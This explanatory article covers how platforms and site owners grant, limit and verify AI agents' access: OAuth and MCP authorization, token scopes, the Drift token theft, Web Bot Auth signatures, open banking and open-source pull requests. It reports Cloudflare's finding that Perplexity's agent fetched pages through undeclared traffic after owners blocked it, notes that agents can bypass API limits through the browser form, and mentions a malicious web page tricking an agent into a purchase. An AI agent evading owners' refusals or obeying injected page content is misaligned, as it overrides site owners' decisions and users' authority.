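Many companies manage their employees' logins with Microsoft's Entra, which has two types of permissions for apps. With a delegated permission, the app acts for an employee who has logged in and can reach only what that employee can. With an application permission, the app acts by itself and might read every mailbox in the company, so only an administrator can grant it. For many delegated permissions, the company can decide whether employees may consent without an administrator. In July 2025, Microsoft began changing its default settings so that employees can't give outside apps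 access to the company's files without an administrator's approval.

An administrator can also consent for the whole company with one click, and employees then don't see a consent screen. This is the reverse of the classic token, because the owner has agreed but the user may not know that an agent can act in her name. The administrator has to judge a list of technical permissions for a product she may never have used, and if she is busy, she may approve whatever a colleague is waiting for.

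### How the Model Context Protocol grants access

GitHub and Microsoft designed these systems for their own platforms. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a general standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A system owner runs an MCP server, which offers a set of actions, and the agent's software calls them as a client. Authorization is optional in the current version, dated 28 July 2026, so a theatre could let any client read its programme through an MCP server without a login. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies what happens when the server requires authorization.

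Suppose the theatre puts an MCP server in front of its booking API and creates two scopes, `seats:read` for looking up available seats and `orders:create` for buying them. Ana's agent has never used the server.

1. The agent asks for Saturday's free seats without a token. The server answers with the error "401 Unauthorized", the scope the agent needs and the address of a file about the server:

```
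HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://api.theatre.example
    /.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="seats:read"
```

2. From that file, the agent learns which authorization server issues tokens for the theatre. This may be the theatre's own or one that a login company runs for it.

3. The agent identifies itself. If the theatre has registered the agent's provider in advance, the agent uses the identifier that the theatre assigned. Otherwise it can give a web address where the provider publishes a description of the agent, and the authorization server fetches it. An older method, by which a client could register itself on the spot, remains only for compatibility.

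4. The agent opens the authorization server's page in Ana's browser. She logs in with her theatre account, sees which agent is asking and what it wants to do, and approves.

5. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the agent exchanges it for a token. It also has to supply a secret that it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.

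6. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the server returns the free seats.

Ana never gives the agent her password. The token works only at the server she approved it for, because the agent must name that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. If the agent also uses a dishonest ticket site, the site can't take the token it receives and use it at the theatre.

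The July version also tightened a check on the reply in step 5. If the reply includes the name of the authorization server that sent it, the client must now compare that name with the one it expected, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorization server could trick a client into sending that server a code issued by another.

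Ana consents explicitly in step 4, but what the theatre has consented to depends on step 3. If the theatre accepts only providers that it has registered or whose web domains it has approved, each token reflects its decision about that provider. If it accepts any web address, it has agreed to access within its scopes and limits but not to any particular agent. A small theatre can't vet every provider, so it may reasonably prefer this, as long as its limits also hold against a badly made agent.

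A company can handle step 4 for its employees. Under an extension that MCP released on 18 June 2026, the company's login system grants an employee's agent access to every approved server when she logs in, according to rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026). The company's administrator approves the outside servers in place of the employee, but each server's owner still has to decide whether to trust grants from that company.

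### Two orders at the theatre

The theatre can combine its two scopes with four other rules:

| Rule | The theatre's setting |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Four tickets per customer and performance, counting website orders |
| Rate | 30 requests a minute for each token |
| Expiry | One hour, renewable without a new login for 30 days |
| Revocation | By Ana for her own agent, or by the theatre for one customer or for a provider's agent everywhere |

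Ana approved only `seats:read`. When her agent finds two seats at £38 each and tries to order them, the server returns "403 Forbidden" with the error `insufficient_scope` and lists `orders:create` as the required scope. The agent asks Ana for both scopes so that it keeps `seats:read`, and she approves them in her browser.

The agent then sends the order again with its new token. The server checks that the token was meant for it, hasn't expired and includes `orders:create`. It finds that Ana has no tickets for Saturday yet and that the agent has sent seven requests in the past minute. It sells the agent the two seats for £76. The price is also within Ana's £80 budget, which the theatre could learn only from a delegation credential.

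Twenty minutes later Ana wants three more seats for friends. The token is still valid and has the right scope, but she would then have five tickets, so the booking API refuses:

```
HTTP/1.1 422 Unprocessable Content

{ "error": "ticket_limit",
  "limit": 4,
  "already_bought": 2,
  "requested": 3 }
```

The theatre shouldn't use `insufficient_scope` here. A client that gets that error normally asks its user for more permission, and Ana can't grant an exception to the theatre's rule. With the numbers in the reply, the agent can offer to buy two more seats instead.

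The theatre has to count tickets by customer rather than by token, or Ana could connect three agents and buy twelve seats. It also needs to limit each provider's total requests, because a provider with a thousand customers holds a thousand tokens, each with its own rate limit. To set that limit, the theatre has to know which tokens belong to the same provider.

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many servers check a token's signature and expiry time but don't ask the authorization server whether the token has been revoked. On such a server, a revoked token keeps working until it expires, in this case for up to an hour. The theatre can check the token on every order against a list of revoked tokens, and skip that check for requests that only read data.

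### Excessive scopes and forgotten installations

A credential limits an agent only if its scopes are narrow. An OAuth app that only needs to read private code on GitHub has to request the `repo` scope, which also lets it edit the code and change the repository's settings. The user can't grant read access alone. GitHub cites this problem in recommending GitHub Apps instead. Developers also have an incentive to ask for too much at the start, because each later request interrupts the user. MCP's designers try to counter this by having clients start with the scopes the server names and request others when they need them. But a user who gets many such requests may stop reading them.

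Owners also forget what they have admitted. A GitHub App remains installed when the person who set it up leaves the organisation, and OAuth tokens on GitHub stay active until someone revokes them. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, says he found that every tool his team had tried and dropped had left an authorization behind. His interviewer, GitHub's Andrea Griffiths, checked her own settings during the conversation and found the same. GitHub removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, but a forgotten agent that still runs every night would keep its token in use.

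### Stolen tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift read and update customers' Salesforce databases, which hold sales and support records. Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to the security firm Mandiant. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

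Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used these tokens to export data from the databases of Drift's customers, and searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. Google's threat-intelligence team estimated that the theft might affect more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

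Each of these organisations had connected Drift to its database, so the attackers could send requests with valid tokens and didn't have to deceive any of them. The owners had consented to one agent, but anyone who held its credentials could use the same access. A single theft at the provider therefore affected hundreds of owners, who could not have prevented it there.

Narrower scopes would have helped, since an agent that greets website visitors has little need to export years of support records. A one-hour expiry limits an attacker who copies only the token, but one who takes the means of renewing it, or the private key of a GitHub App, can keep making new tokens until someone notices. A daily cap on how much data any token can fetch would limit the damage to the theatre even if its provider never reported the theft.

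### Agents that don't use the API

Ana's agent, Comet, can bypass the booking API by opening the theatre's order form in her browser, where she is already logged in and no scope applies to it. Similarly, on GitHub, an agent in its user's browser can do anything the user can.

If an API is slower, more expensive or more restrictive than the website, developers have a reason to use the website instead. The theatre should therefore enforce its four-ticket limit in the sales system that both the API and the website use. It can also make the API more useful, for example by holding seats for ten minutes while the agent asks Ana to confirm, or by returning exact prices that an agent might misread on a web page. Scopes are most effective when no ordinary page offers the same action, as with a ticket agency's bulk orders.

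### API terms and fees that exclude rivals

A platform that admits agents one by one can also choose its competitors. In 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge $0.24 for every 1,000 API requests. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year, and he closed the app that June. Reddit had costs to recover, but its price excluded Apollo as effectively as a ban would have.

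Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, changed its API terms in May 2025 to forbid the bulk export of messages. It also limited many outside apps to one request a minute for reading conversations, with at most 15 messages per request, unless Slack had approved them for its marketplace. Companies such as Glean copy a customer's messages into an index that their AI tools can search, and Salesforce also sells AI tools. Glean's customers had agreed to this use of their messages, but Glean also needed Slack's permission. Slack said the change would protect customers' data, and the Drift breach three months later showed that the risk was real.

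Meta went further with WhatsApp. From January 2026, its terms barred companies whose main product is a general AI assistant from offering it through WhatsApp's business interface, while Meta's own assistant remained available. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025, before the rule had taken full effect. A regulator that looked only for such bans would miss Reddit's price and Slack's rate limit.

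### Open banking: access without the owner's veto

European law has already taken away banks' right to refuse budgeting apps that their customers choose to use. These apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords and log in as them, much as some AI agents do now. Banks objected that they couldn't tell the app from the customer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, gave customers a right to use such services and set conditions for everyone involved.

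A company that wants to read bank accounts or start payments needs a licence or registration from a national regulator. It must identify itself to the bank, normally with a digital certificate, and the customer must explicitly consent. The bank must provide an interface for the company and can't require a contract first. It may refuse the company only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to the regulator.

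The EU's technical rules also limit what providers can do. For example, a provider may normally fetch a customer's information no more than four times a day when the customer isn't actively requesting it. So although banks can no longer choose which providers to admit, they are still protected against excessive use.

Perplexity had little to gain by identifying Comet to Amazon, but under open banking, a provider that identifies itself gains a right of access. This arrangement depends on regulators checking providers and on banks handling only a few kinds of request, mostly for balances, transactions and payments. Extending it to every shop would require many more interfaces, and someone would have to pay for them.

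The United States hasn't settled who pays for access to customer data, even in banking. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under it that required banks to share the data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorized. Banks sued the same day. The bureau decided under the new administration to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the old one in the meantime.

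JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told the companies that collect data for financial apps that it would charge them. By November 2025 it had agreed on payment with the companies that made more than 95% of the requests it received. PYMNTS's *Open Banking Moves From Data Rights to Data Pricing* (2026) describes an American debate that has moved from who controls the data to what access should cost.

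The bureau intends to lift the prohibition on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). On 5 August, Berry reported in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) that the Trump administration was reviewing the proposal, which the bureau had not yet released. Banks argue that they pay to build and secure the interfaces, while app companies answer that customers shouldn't have to pay for their own data. If banks may charge whatever they like, they could price out a rival, as Reddit did with Apollo. A cap based on cost would prevent that, but someone would have to determine the cost. Experts expect either the banks or the financial-technology companies to sue, depending on the fees the rule allows, as Berry reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

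## Verifying which agent is calling and handling the rest

Every program that places orders through the theatre's booking API needs a token, so the theatre knows whose account it is using. Anyone can open the theatre's web pages without a token, so to treat agents differently there, the theatre first has to find out which one sent the request. It normally has only the user agent string and the IP address to go on, and both are weak evidence of which agent is calling.

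A scraper can call itself ChatGPT-User in its user agent string, and a site that responds by blocking that name blocks OpenAI's agent too because of someone else's conduct. Honest agents may also have a reason to omit their names. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

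An IP address belongs to a machine, and many agent providers rent their machines from cloud companies, so another customer may be using the same address next month. Providers can buy their own addresses, but these are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous user. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) adds that a site that blocks an address also blocks everyone else who uses it, now or in the future. People blocked by mistake don't learn why or what they could do about it.

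### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a cryptographic signature. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft, dated 1 September 2026. The agent's provider creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to make new signatures.

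Suppose Ana uses an agent whose provider owns the domain `agent.example`.

1. The provider creates the key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory. The file has a fixed place on the provider's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.

2. When the agent requests a page from the theatre, it adds a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the provider's domain.

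3. The agent lists the parts of the request that it is going to sign. It must include the theatre's host name or the full address of the page, and it must include the Signature-Agent header. It may add other parts.

4. It adds the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, and signs all of this with the private key. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours.

5. The theatre's server reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks out the key that matches the fingerprint.

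6. The server checks the signature against that key and against the request it received. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part, and the server should also reject a signature that has expired.

A signed request for Saturday's programme could look like this:

```
GET /programme/saturday HTTP/1.1
Host: theatre.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
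    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000;
    expires=1796472300;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh...";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k9Xv2bQ...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Where the theatre can find the public key |
| `"@method" "@authority" "@path"` | The signature covers the word GET, the host name and the page |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | It also covers the Signature-Agent header, so nobody can substitute another provider's domain |
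| `created`, `expires` | Noon (UTC) on 5 December 2026 and five minutes later, in seconds since 1970 |
| `keyid` | The fingerprint of the key |
| `tag` | The signature is for Web Bot Auth rather than some other purpose |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The agent in this example signs more than it has to. If it had signed only the host name and the Signature-Agent header, anyone who got hold of the request could reuse the signature anywhere on the theatre's site until it expired, even on an order for forty seats. The number of seats is in the body of the order, and a signature covers the body only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body, and signs that too.

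The theatre can ask for more parts of an order to be signed by answering it with "403 Forbidden" and an `Accept-Signature` header that lists them. The minimum is enough for reading the programme, but for orders the theatre should ask for the method, the page, the digest and a one-time number, so that it can recognise a copy of an order it has already received.

Sometimes a server can't complete the check, for example because the provider's key directory is down. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish these requests from ones with a bad signature, and to treat the failure as one piece of evidence among others. The draft has no quick remedy for a stolen key. The provider can delete the key from its directory, but each site will keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires.

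This scheme works less well for an agent in Ana's own browser. If the provider shipped its private key with every copy of the browser, somebody would extract it. The provider could keep the key on its servers and have the browser request a signature for each page, but that only works if the provider is willing to identify its agent. Perplexity, for example, chose not to label Comet even in the user agent string.

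### What a valid signature proves

The theatre now knows that someone who holds a key published at `agent.example` signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major are explicit that it knows nothing more. A ticket tout can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If the theatre blocks him, he can register another domain the next day. The protocol is meant for honest providers that want sites to recognise them.

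Recognition is useful because the theatre can keep a record of past orders. If `agent.example` has placed 300 orders without a complaint, the theatre has some reason to trust the next one. The provider can change its keys without losing that record, because the record is tied to the address of the key directory.

The signature gives the theatre a name to write in a refusal, which it needs to use the third clause proposed for its terms. The signature doesn't give the agent the theatre's permission. It also can't establish that Ana authorised the order, because it looks the same whether she asked for two seats or a malicious web page tricked her agent into buying ten.

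A site can still be fooled if it stores public keys without recording where it found each one. A tout could sign with his own key, write OpenAI's domain in the Signature-Agent header, and pass as OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't prevent this, because the site would never consult OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the key and the header's address together.

### Progress towards a standard

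The IETF created a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers crawlers and agents that act for users, but only on sites meant for people. The theatre's booking API is outside that scope and would keep using tokens. The charter also excludes identifying the user and detecting bots that don't use the protocol.

The group got off to a poor start. According to the IETF's (2025) minutes of the November meeting, several participants objected that nobody had established what problem the protocol was supposed to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss this, and one of them, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun". The charter had set April 2026 as the date for sending finished specifications to the IETF's approval body. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only in September, and details such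 as header syntax may still change.

OpenAI already signs ChatGPT Agent's requests, though the standard isn't finished. *web-bot-auth*, a guide for site owners, reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the hosting company Vercel check such signatures. A theatre whose website runs behind one of these three companies may not need to write any code to check them itself.

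### Agent cards and registries

If the theatre has never heard of `agent.example`, a valid signature doesn't help it much. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that providers also publish a description of each agent, called a card:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/card",
  "client_name": "Example Shopper",
  "contacts": ["mailto:help@agent.example"],
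  "jwks_uri": "https://agent.example/.well-known
    /http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleShopper",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "ticket purchases",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The theatre learns from this card which name to use for the agent in robots.txt, whether the provider claims to follow that file, and how many requests a second to expect. The card also lists an address for complaints, which is useful because under *Power Ventures* a refusal works best when it reaches the company concerned.

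The format originated in crawling, and `trigger` still has only two permitted values, "crawler" and "fetcher". An agent that buys tickets would have to call itself a fetcher, just like a program that only reads a page. Everything in the card is the provider's own claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites to treat it as verified behaviour. If a provider promises to follow robots.txt and doesn't, the theatre can at least cite the public statement when it complains.

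A registry is a list of such cards or key directories. Anyone can publish one, for example as a file on GitHub, and a site that subscribes to it can recognise every agent on the list. The theatre could then leave the vetting to someone with more time, but it would have to trust whoever decides which agents go on the list, as Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci (2025) acknowledge in *Registry*. The working group hasn't adopted the proposal, and parts of it, such as the format for request rates, are unfinished.

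### Proving what the user authorised

In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a delegation credential that would supply the proof of Ana's authority missing from Web Bot Auth. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and has three parts. An identity token establishes who Ana is. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. A delegation token records that Ana has authorised the agent to do certain things until a certain time.

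A service would check the signatures on all three, make sure they refer to one another, and compare the requested action with the scope, which in Ana's case would be two tickets for at most £80. Ana probably gave her instructions in ordinary language, so they need to be turned into rules that a server can apply. South and colleagues want software to translate them and produce permissions that people can inspect.

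Such a credential might reveal more than Ana would like. The theatre has fixed prices, but a seller that sets a price for each customer could charge her more if it knew she would pay up to £80. It would be safer for someone other than the seller to compare the price with her limit.

Payment networks are well placed to verify which agent is making a purchase. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, an agent pays with a token in place of the card number. The network can tie the token to a registered agent and to limits the cardholder has agreed to. The seller doesn't have to see those limits.

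Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves agents and makes their public keys available to sellers. Each signature has a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a one-time number to prevent reuse. The agent can also attach signed information about the customer and the payment, so that the seller can match the customer to an existing account.

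Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closer to recording both permissions. It uses signed statements called mandates. One kind records what the user asked for, and another records the exact contents and price of a basket. In the original design, the seller signs the basket before the buyer approves it. If the theatre signs a basket with two seats at £38 and Ana then signs it, either can later prove that both agreed to the same sale.

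All three schemes focus on the purchase. They don't specify how often the agent may reload the seat map beforehand, or whether it may be on the site at all.

### Exclusion and the anonymous alternative

Site owners can refuse an agent more easily once it has identified itself. At the November meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for the public. It might send a bot to find out what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or turn it away. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, add that a government site might block bots that track law enforcement, and that a housing site might block bots that look for discrimination.

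Signing is optional, but if most commercial agents sign, a site can give unsigned visitors slow service or none. Consumer Reports will then have to choose between identifying itself and staying away. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything and that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests worse, but sites can do so without support from a technical draft. Gillmor thought the protocol's overall effect might be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

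Nottingham also reports the opposite view, that site owners deserve finer control given the volume of AI traffic, which some people hold. He points out that some bots are powerful compared with the sites they visit. Signatures could also help small developers. New developers on a rented server currently share a reputation with everyone else who uses its IP address, and lose it when they change hosts. A key lets them build their own reputation, though how much that helps depends on whether sites give unknown signers a chance.

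Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to control bots without identifying them. A bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets a published requirement, such as belonging to a registered company, and gives it an endorsement. When the bot visits a new site, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, a technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor. The site then gives it a credential valid for a limited number of requests.

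The proof contains a number that stays the same for one bot on one site during a set period. If the bot asks for a second credential within that period, the site receives the same number and refuses. The number is different on another site, so the two sites can't tell that they had the same visitor.

The theatre could use this to stop bots from sending too many requests to its seat map without learning whose bots they were. But it couldn't ban one badly made agent or check how that agent had behaved. It could only complain to the anchor or refuse every bot the anchor had endorsed. This trade-off seems good for reading public pages but bad for buying tickets, since Ana has logged in anyway and the theatre may need to know which agent made a mistake. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design hasn't yet had much security analysis. The working group still takes it seriously. The agenda for its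 July meeting allotted 40 minutes to each of the two proposals (IETF, 2026).

### Gatekeepers

Cloudflare helped write the signature protocol and the registry proposal. It also checks signatures for websites that use its network, decides which bots to list as verified, and sells tools for blocking and charging the others. An Amazon engineer co-wrote the registry proposal, while Amazon's store keeps other companies' agents out. Critics worry that a few such companies will decide which agents can use the web.

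Defenders of the protocol can point out that it has no central authority. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any site can check it without asking Cloudflare. The group's charter also calls for avoiding architectural bottlenecks.

At the November meeting John Levine compared the problem to email. Anyone may run a mail server, but the spam filters of a few large providers largely decide whether its messages arrive. A few companies could similarly decide which agents get through, even under a completely open protocol, because a small theatre won't vet agent providers itself and will accept whatever list its hosting company supplies. The theatre should at least make sure it can admit providers the list would block and block providers it would admit.

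Payment networks have more control over which agents take part, since an agent needs Visa's approval to join Visa's scheme and can't just publish its own key. Networks have good reason to be selective because they have to deal with fraudulent payments, but a shop that relied on their approval for ordinary browsing would apply the same selection to visitors who aren't paying for anything.

### What users reveal

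If a million people use the same agent, a site can learn from its signature only that one of them is visiting. A person who runs her own agent on her own domain would be the only user of her key, so every site she visited could recognise her by it. Meunier and Major recommend keys that stand for a company, a role or a product rather than an individual, and advise against long-lived identifiers where they aren't needed.

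Ana gives up little privacy by using a signed agent to buy tickets, because the theatre already has her name and card payment. She gives up more if she has to present a signature or, worse, a delegation credential to read the programme. The theatre has no good reason to demand either for a page it would show to anyone.

### What to do with unsigned requests

Most requests have no signature, including nearly all of those from people. An owner can respond in five ways:

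| Response | What the visitor experiences | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The page loads normally | Abusive bots get the same service as customers |
| Limit | Too many requests bring a delay or an error | People who share an address may share its limit |
| Challenge | A test has to be passed first | It annoys people and shuts some disabled people out |
| Charge | The site asks for payment | It works only if the visitor can identify itself and pay |
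| Block | The site refuses | People whom it mistakes for bots can't get in |

Rate limits are useful because the owner doesn't need to know who or what the visitor is. A person who reloads the seat map a thousand times an hour causes the same trouble as a bot. Once customers have logged in, the theatre can count requests by account instead of by IP address, which avoids penalising a whole office or university that shares one address.

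Challenges such as CAPTCHAs work best at payment. An honest agent hands the CAPTCHA to its user, which gives Ana a chance to see what she is about to buy. On the programme page, a CAPTCHA would only stop her agent from reading information the theatre wants to publicise.

Charging crawlers depends on signed requests. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing Pay per crawl, which uses the web's long-neglected "402 Payment Required" error. The site owner sets a price for each request, and a crawler either states that it will pay or receives the error with the price. The crawler must sign its requests so that it can't run up a bill in another company's name. For an unsigned visitor, the charge is in effect a block with an invitation to register. This arrangement suits a newspaper, which sells its pages, but not the theatre, which would be charging crawlers to read its advertising.

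### Cloudflare's defaults and its dispute with Perplexity

Many owners never make this choice themselves. In 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a button to block AI crawlers, and more than a million had used it by 1 July 2025. That day, the company announced that it would ask the owner of every new site at sign-up whether to admit AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. Cloudflare argued that AI companies were taking publishers' work without sending them readers in return.

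Defaults matter because owners often leave settings alone, as most of the artists on Squarespace did. Blocking crawlers by default protects owners who would have objected but never checked the setting, but it also turns away crawlers that some owners would have welcomed. A developer whose crawler is blocked this way can't tell whether the owner chose to block it. The developer should still treat the block as a refusal, because the owner uses Cloudflare to filter visitors. A developer who suspects a mistake should ask the owner.

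In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a category separate from crawlers, called signed agents, for agents that act on a user's instructions and can prove where they come from. ChatGPT Agent was among the first agents included. A site owner can therefore refuse training crawlers and still admit agents that buy things.

That same month Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of ignoring owners' refusals. Customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they had disallowed its programs in robots.txt and blocked them by name. Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and asked Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared programs, further requests came from a program that didn't identify itself. It estimated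 this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared programs. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

Perplexity called the report a sales pitch. It said that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity's traffic with that of Browserbase, which rents cloud browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also objected to the word "crawler", since a user's question prompts each visit. Perplexity argued that its assistant should have the same access as the person it is helping because it doesn't store the page or use it for training.

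Cloudflare's experiment is good evidence that Perplexity could obtain pages whose owner had refused all bots. It doesn't show how often this happened, and outsiders can't check either company's figures. Perplexity's argument about users applies to the experiment, since someone at Cloudflare had asked about each site. But that argument amounts to saying that the owner's refusal shouldn't count, and an owner who blocks Perplexity by name has rejected it. Cloudflare sells tools to stop the behaviour it reported, so its measurements would be more convincing if someone else repeated them.

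Signatures would have narrowed the dispute. If Browserbase's customers signed their requests, each customer would be responsible for its own. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent and the rented browser can both sign a request, and the site can check each signature separately. Cloudflare would still have to infer who had sent any unsigned requests.

### Detection errors

Owners who want to stop unsigned agents have to rely on detectors, and a detector that seems accurate can still block many people. Suppose the theatre's site receives 1,000,000 requests, 3% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of the agents' requests but also wrongly flags 1% of the humans' requests, which is 9,700 requests.

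- Agents send 30,000 requests, and the detector blocks 28,500 of them.
- Humans send 970,000 requests, and the detector blocks 9,700 of them.

The detector blocks 38,200 requests altogether, and 9,700 of these, or about 25%, are human. It is wrong about only one human request in a hundred, but there are so many human requests that the mistakes add up. In general, if agents send a share *p* of all requests, and the detector catches a share *d* of theirs and flags a share *f* of everyone else's, the human share of blocked requests is

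(1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*].

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Agent requests blocked | Human requests blocked | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,500 | 9,700 | 25% |
| Agents send 20% of requests | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| Agents send 0.5% of requests | 4,750 | 9,950 | 68% |
| The detector flags 0.1% of humans | 28,500 | 970 | 3% |

When some agents sign their requests, humans make up a larger share of what the detector blocks. If two thirds of the agents' requests are signed and the theatre handles those separately, only 10,000 agent requests reach the detector. It blocks 9,500 of them and the same 9,700 human requests as before, so just over half of the requests it blocks are now human. An owner who has begun to accept signed agents should therefore reconsider whether blocking the rest is still worthwhile.

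These figures are per request, and a customer makes many requests while choosing seats and paying. If errors were random, someone who made 20 requests would have an 18% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, errors probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as those with unusual browsers or assistive software, who may never manage to buy a ticket.

A real detector may also do worse than the one in the example. Cloudflare's detector missed most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Their own classifier did far better, but they tried it on only 56 students. Even if a detector classifies 56 people correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

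The theatre can estimate whether blocking is worthwhile by comparing the sales it loses when it blocks people with the harm it prevents when it blocks agents. If each wrongly blocked human request loses it £2 in sales on average, the 9,700 errors in the first example cost £19,400. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the 28,500 blocked agent requests would have done more than about 68p of harm each, on average. An agent that reads the programme costs the theatre a tiny fraction of a penny. A tout's order for a sold-out show may do much more harm than 68p, but the detector can't distinguish a tout's software from anyone else's, and some of the orders it stops will be from customers like Ana, whose two tickets the theatre wanted to sell.

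## Consent to agent contributions in open-source projects

An agent that visits the theatre's seat-map library, unlike one buying tickets in its shop, will probably propose a change to the code, usually in a pull request. Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, look after a project's code and decide whether to accept such changes.

An open-source licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so an agent's user needs no further permission to do either. If the maintainers reject the user's change, the user can still publish a separate version of the project that includes it. The maintainers' consent matters for what goes into their own version and for whose proposals they spend time on.

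Until February 2026, GitHub gave maintainers no permanent way to stop strangers from opening pull requests on a public repository, so an agent's developer couldn't infer anything from the absence of a permanent block.

### The cost of an unwanted pull request

Contributors to open-source projects once had to join a mailing list, learn its customs and format their changes by hand. This kept out people who weren't serious, but also some serious contributors. An agent can now produce a pull request in seconds. GitHub wrote in February 2026, in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, that "the cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

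The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem with security reports. From April 2019 they paid people who found security flaws, and they confirmed 87 flaws. More than 15% of submissions were genuine in earlier years but fewer than 5% from 2025 onward, as Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. A drop from 15% to 5% means reading twenty reports to find one real flaw, up from about seven. If a report takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend 40 hours per real flaw instead of about 13. They stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

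Reviewers also lose one of their reasons for doing the work when an agent writes the code. The developers of Godot, a free game engine, review newcomers' code partly to train future maintainers. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that volunteers find it hard to justify reviewing when their feedback goes to a machine. The feedback isn't always wasted, since a developer can save it in a file for her agent to read next time, but the agent won't become a Godot maintainer.

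### From the Copilot dispute to GitHub's controls

On 19 May 2025, GitHub released previews of two features of its AI assistant, Copilot. One wrote issues (bug reports or requests) from a user's description, and the other was a coding agent that could open pull requests by itself. The software developer Andi McClure asked GitHub to let maintainers block both, and her post received more than 500 upvotes in less than a day, according to *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2025).

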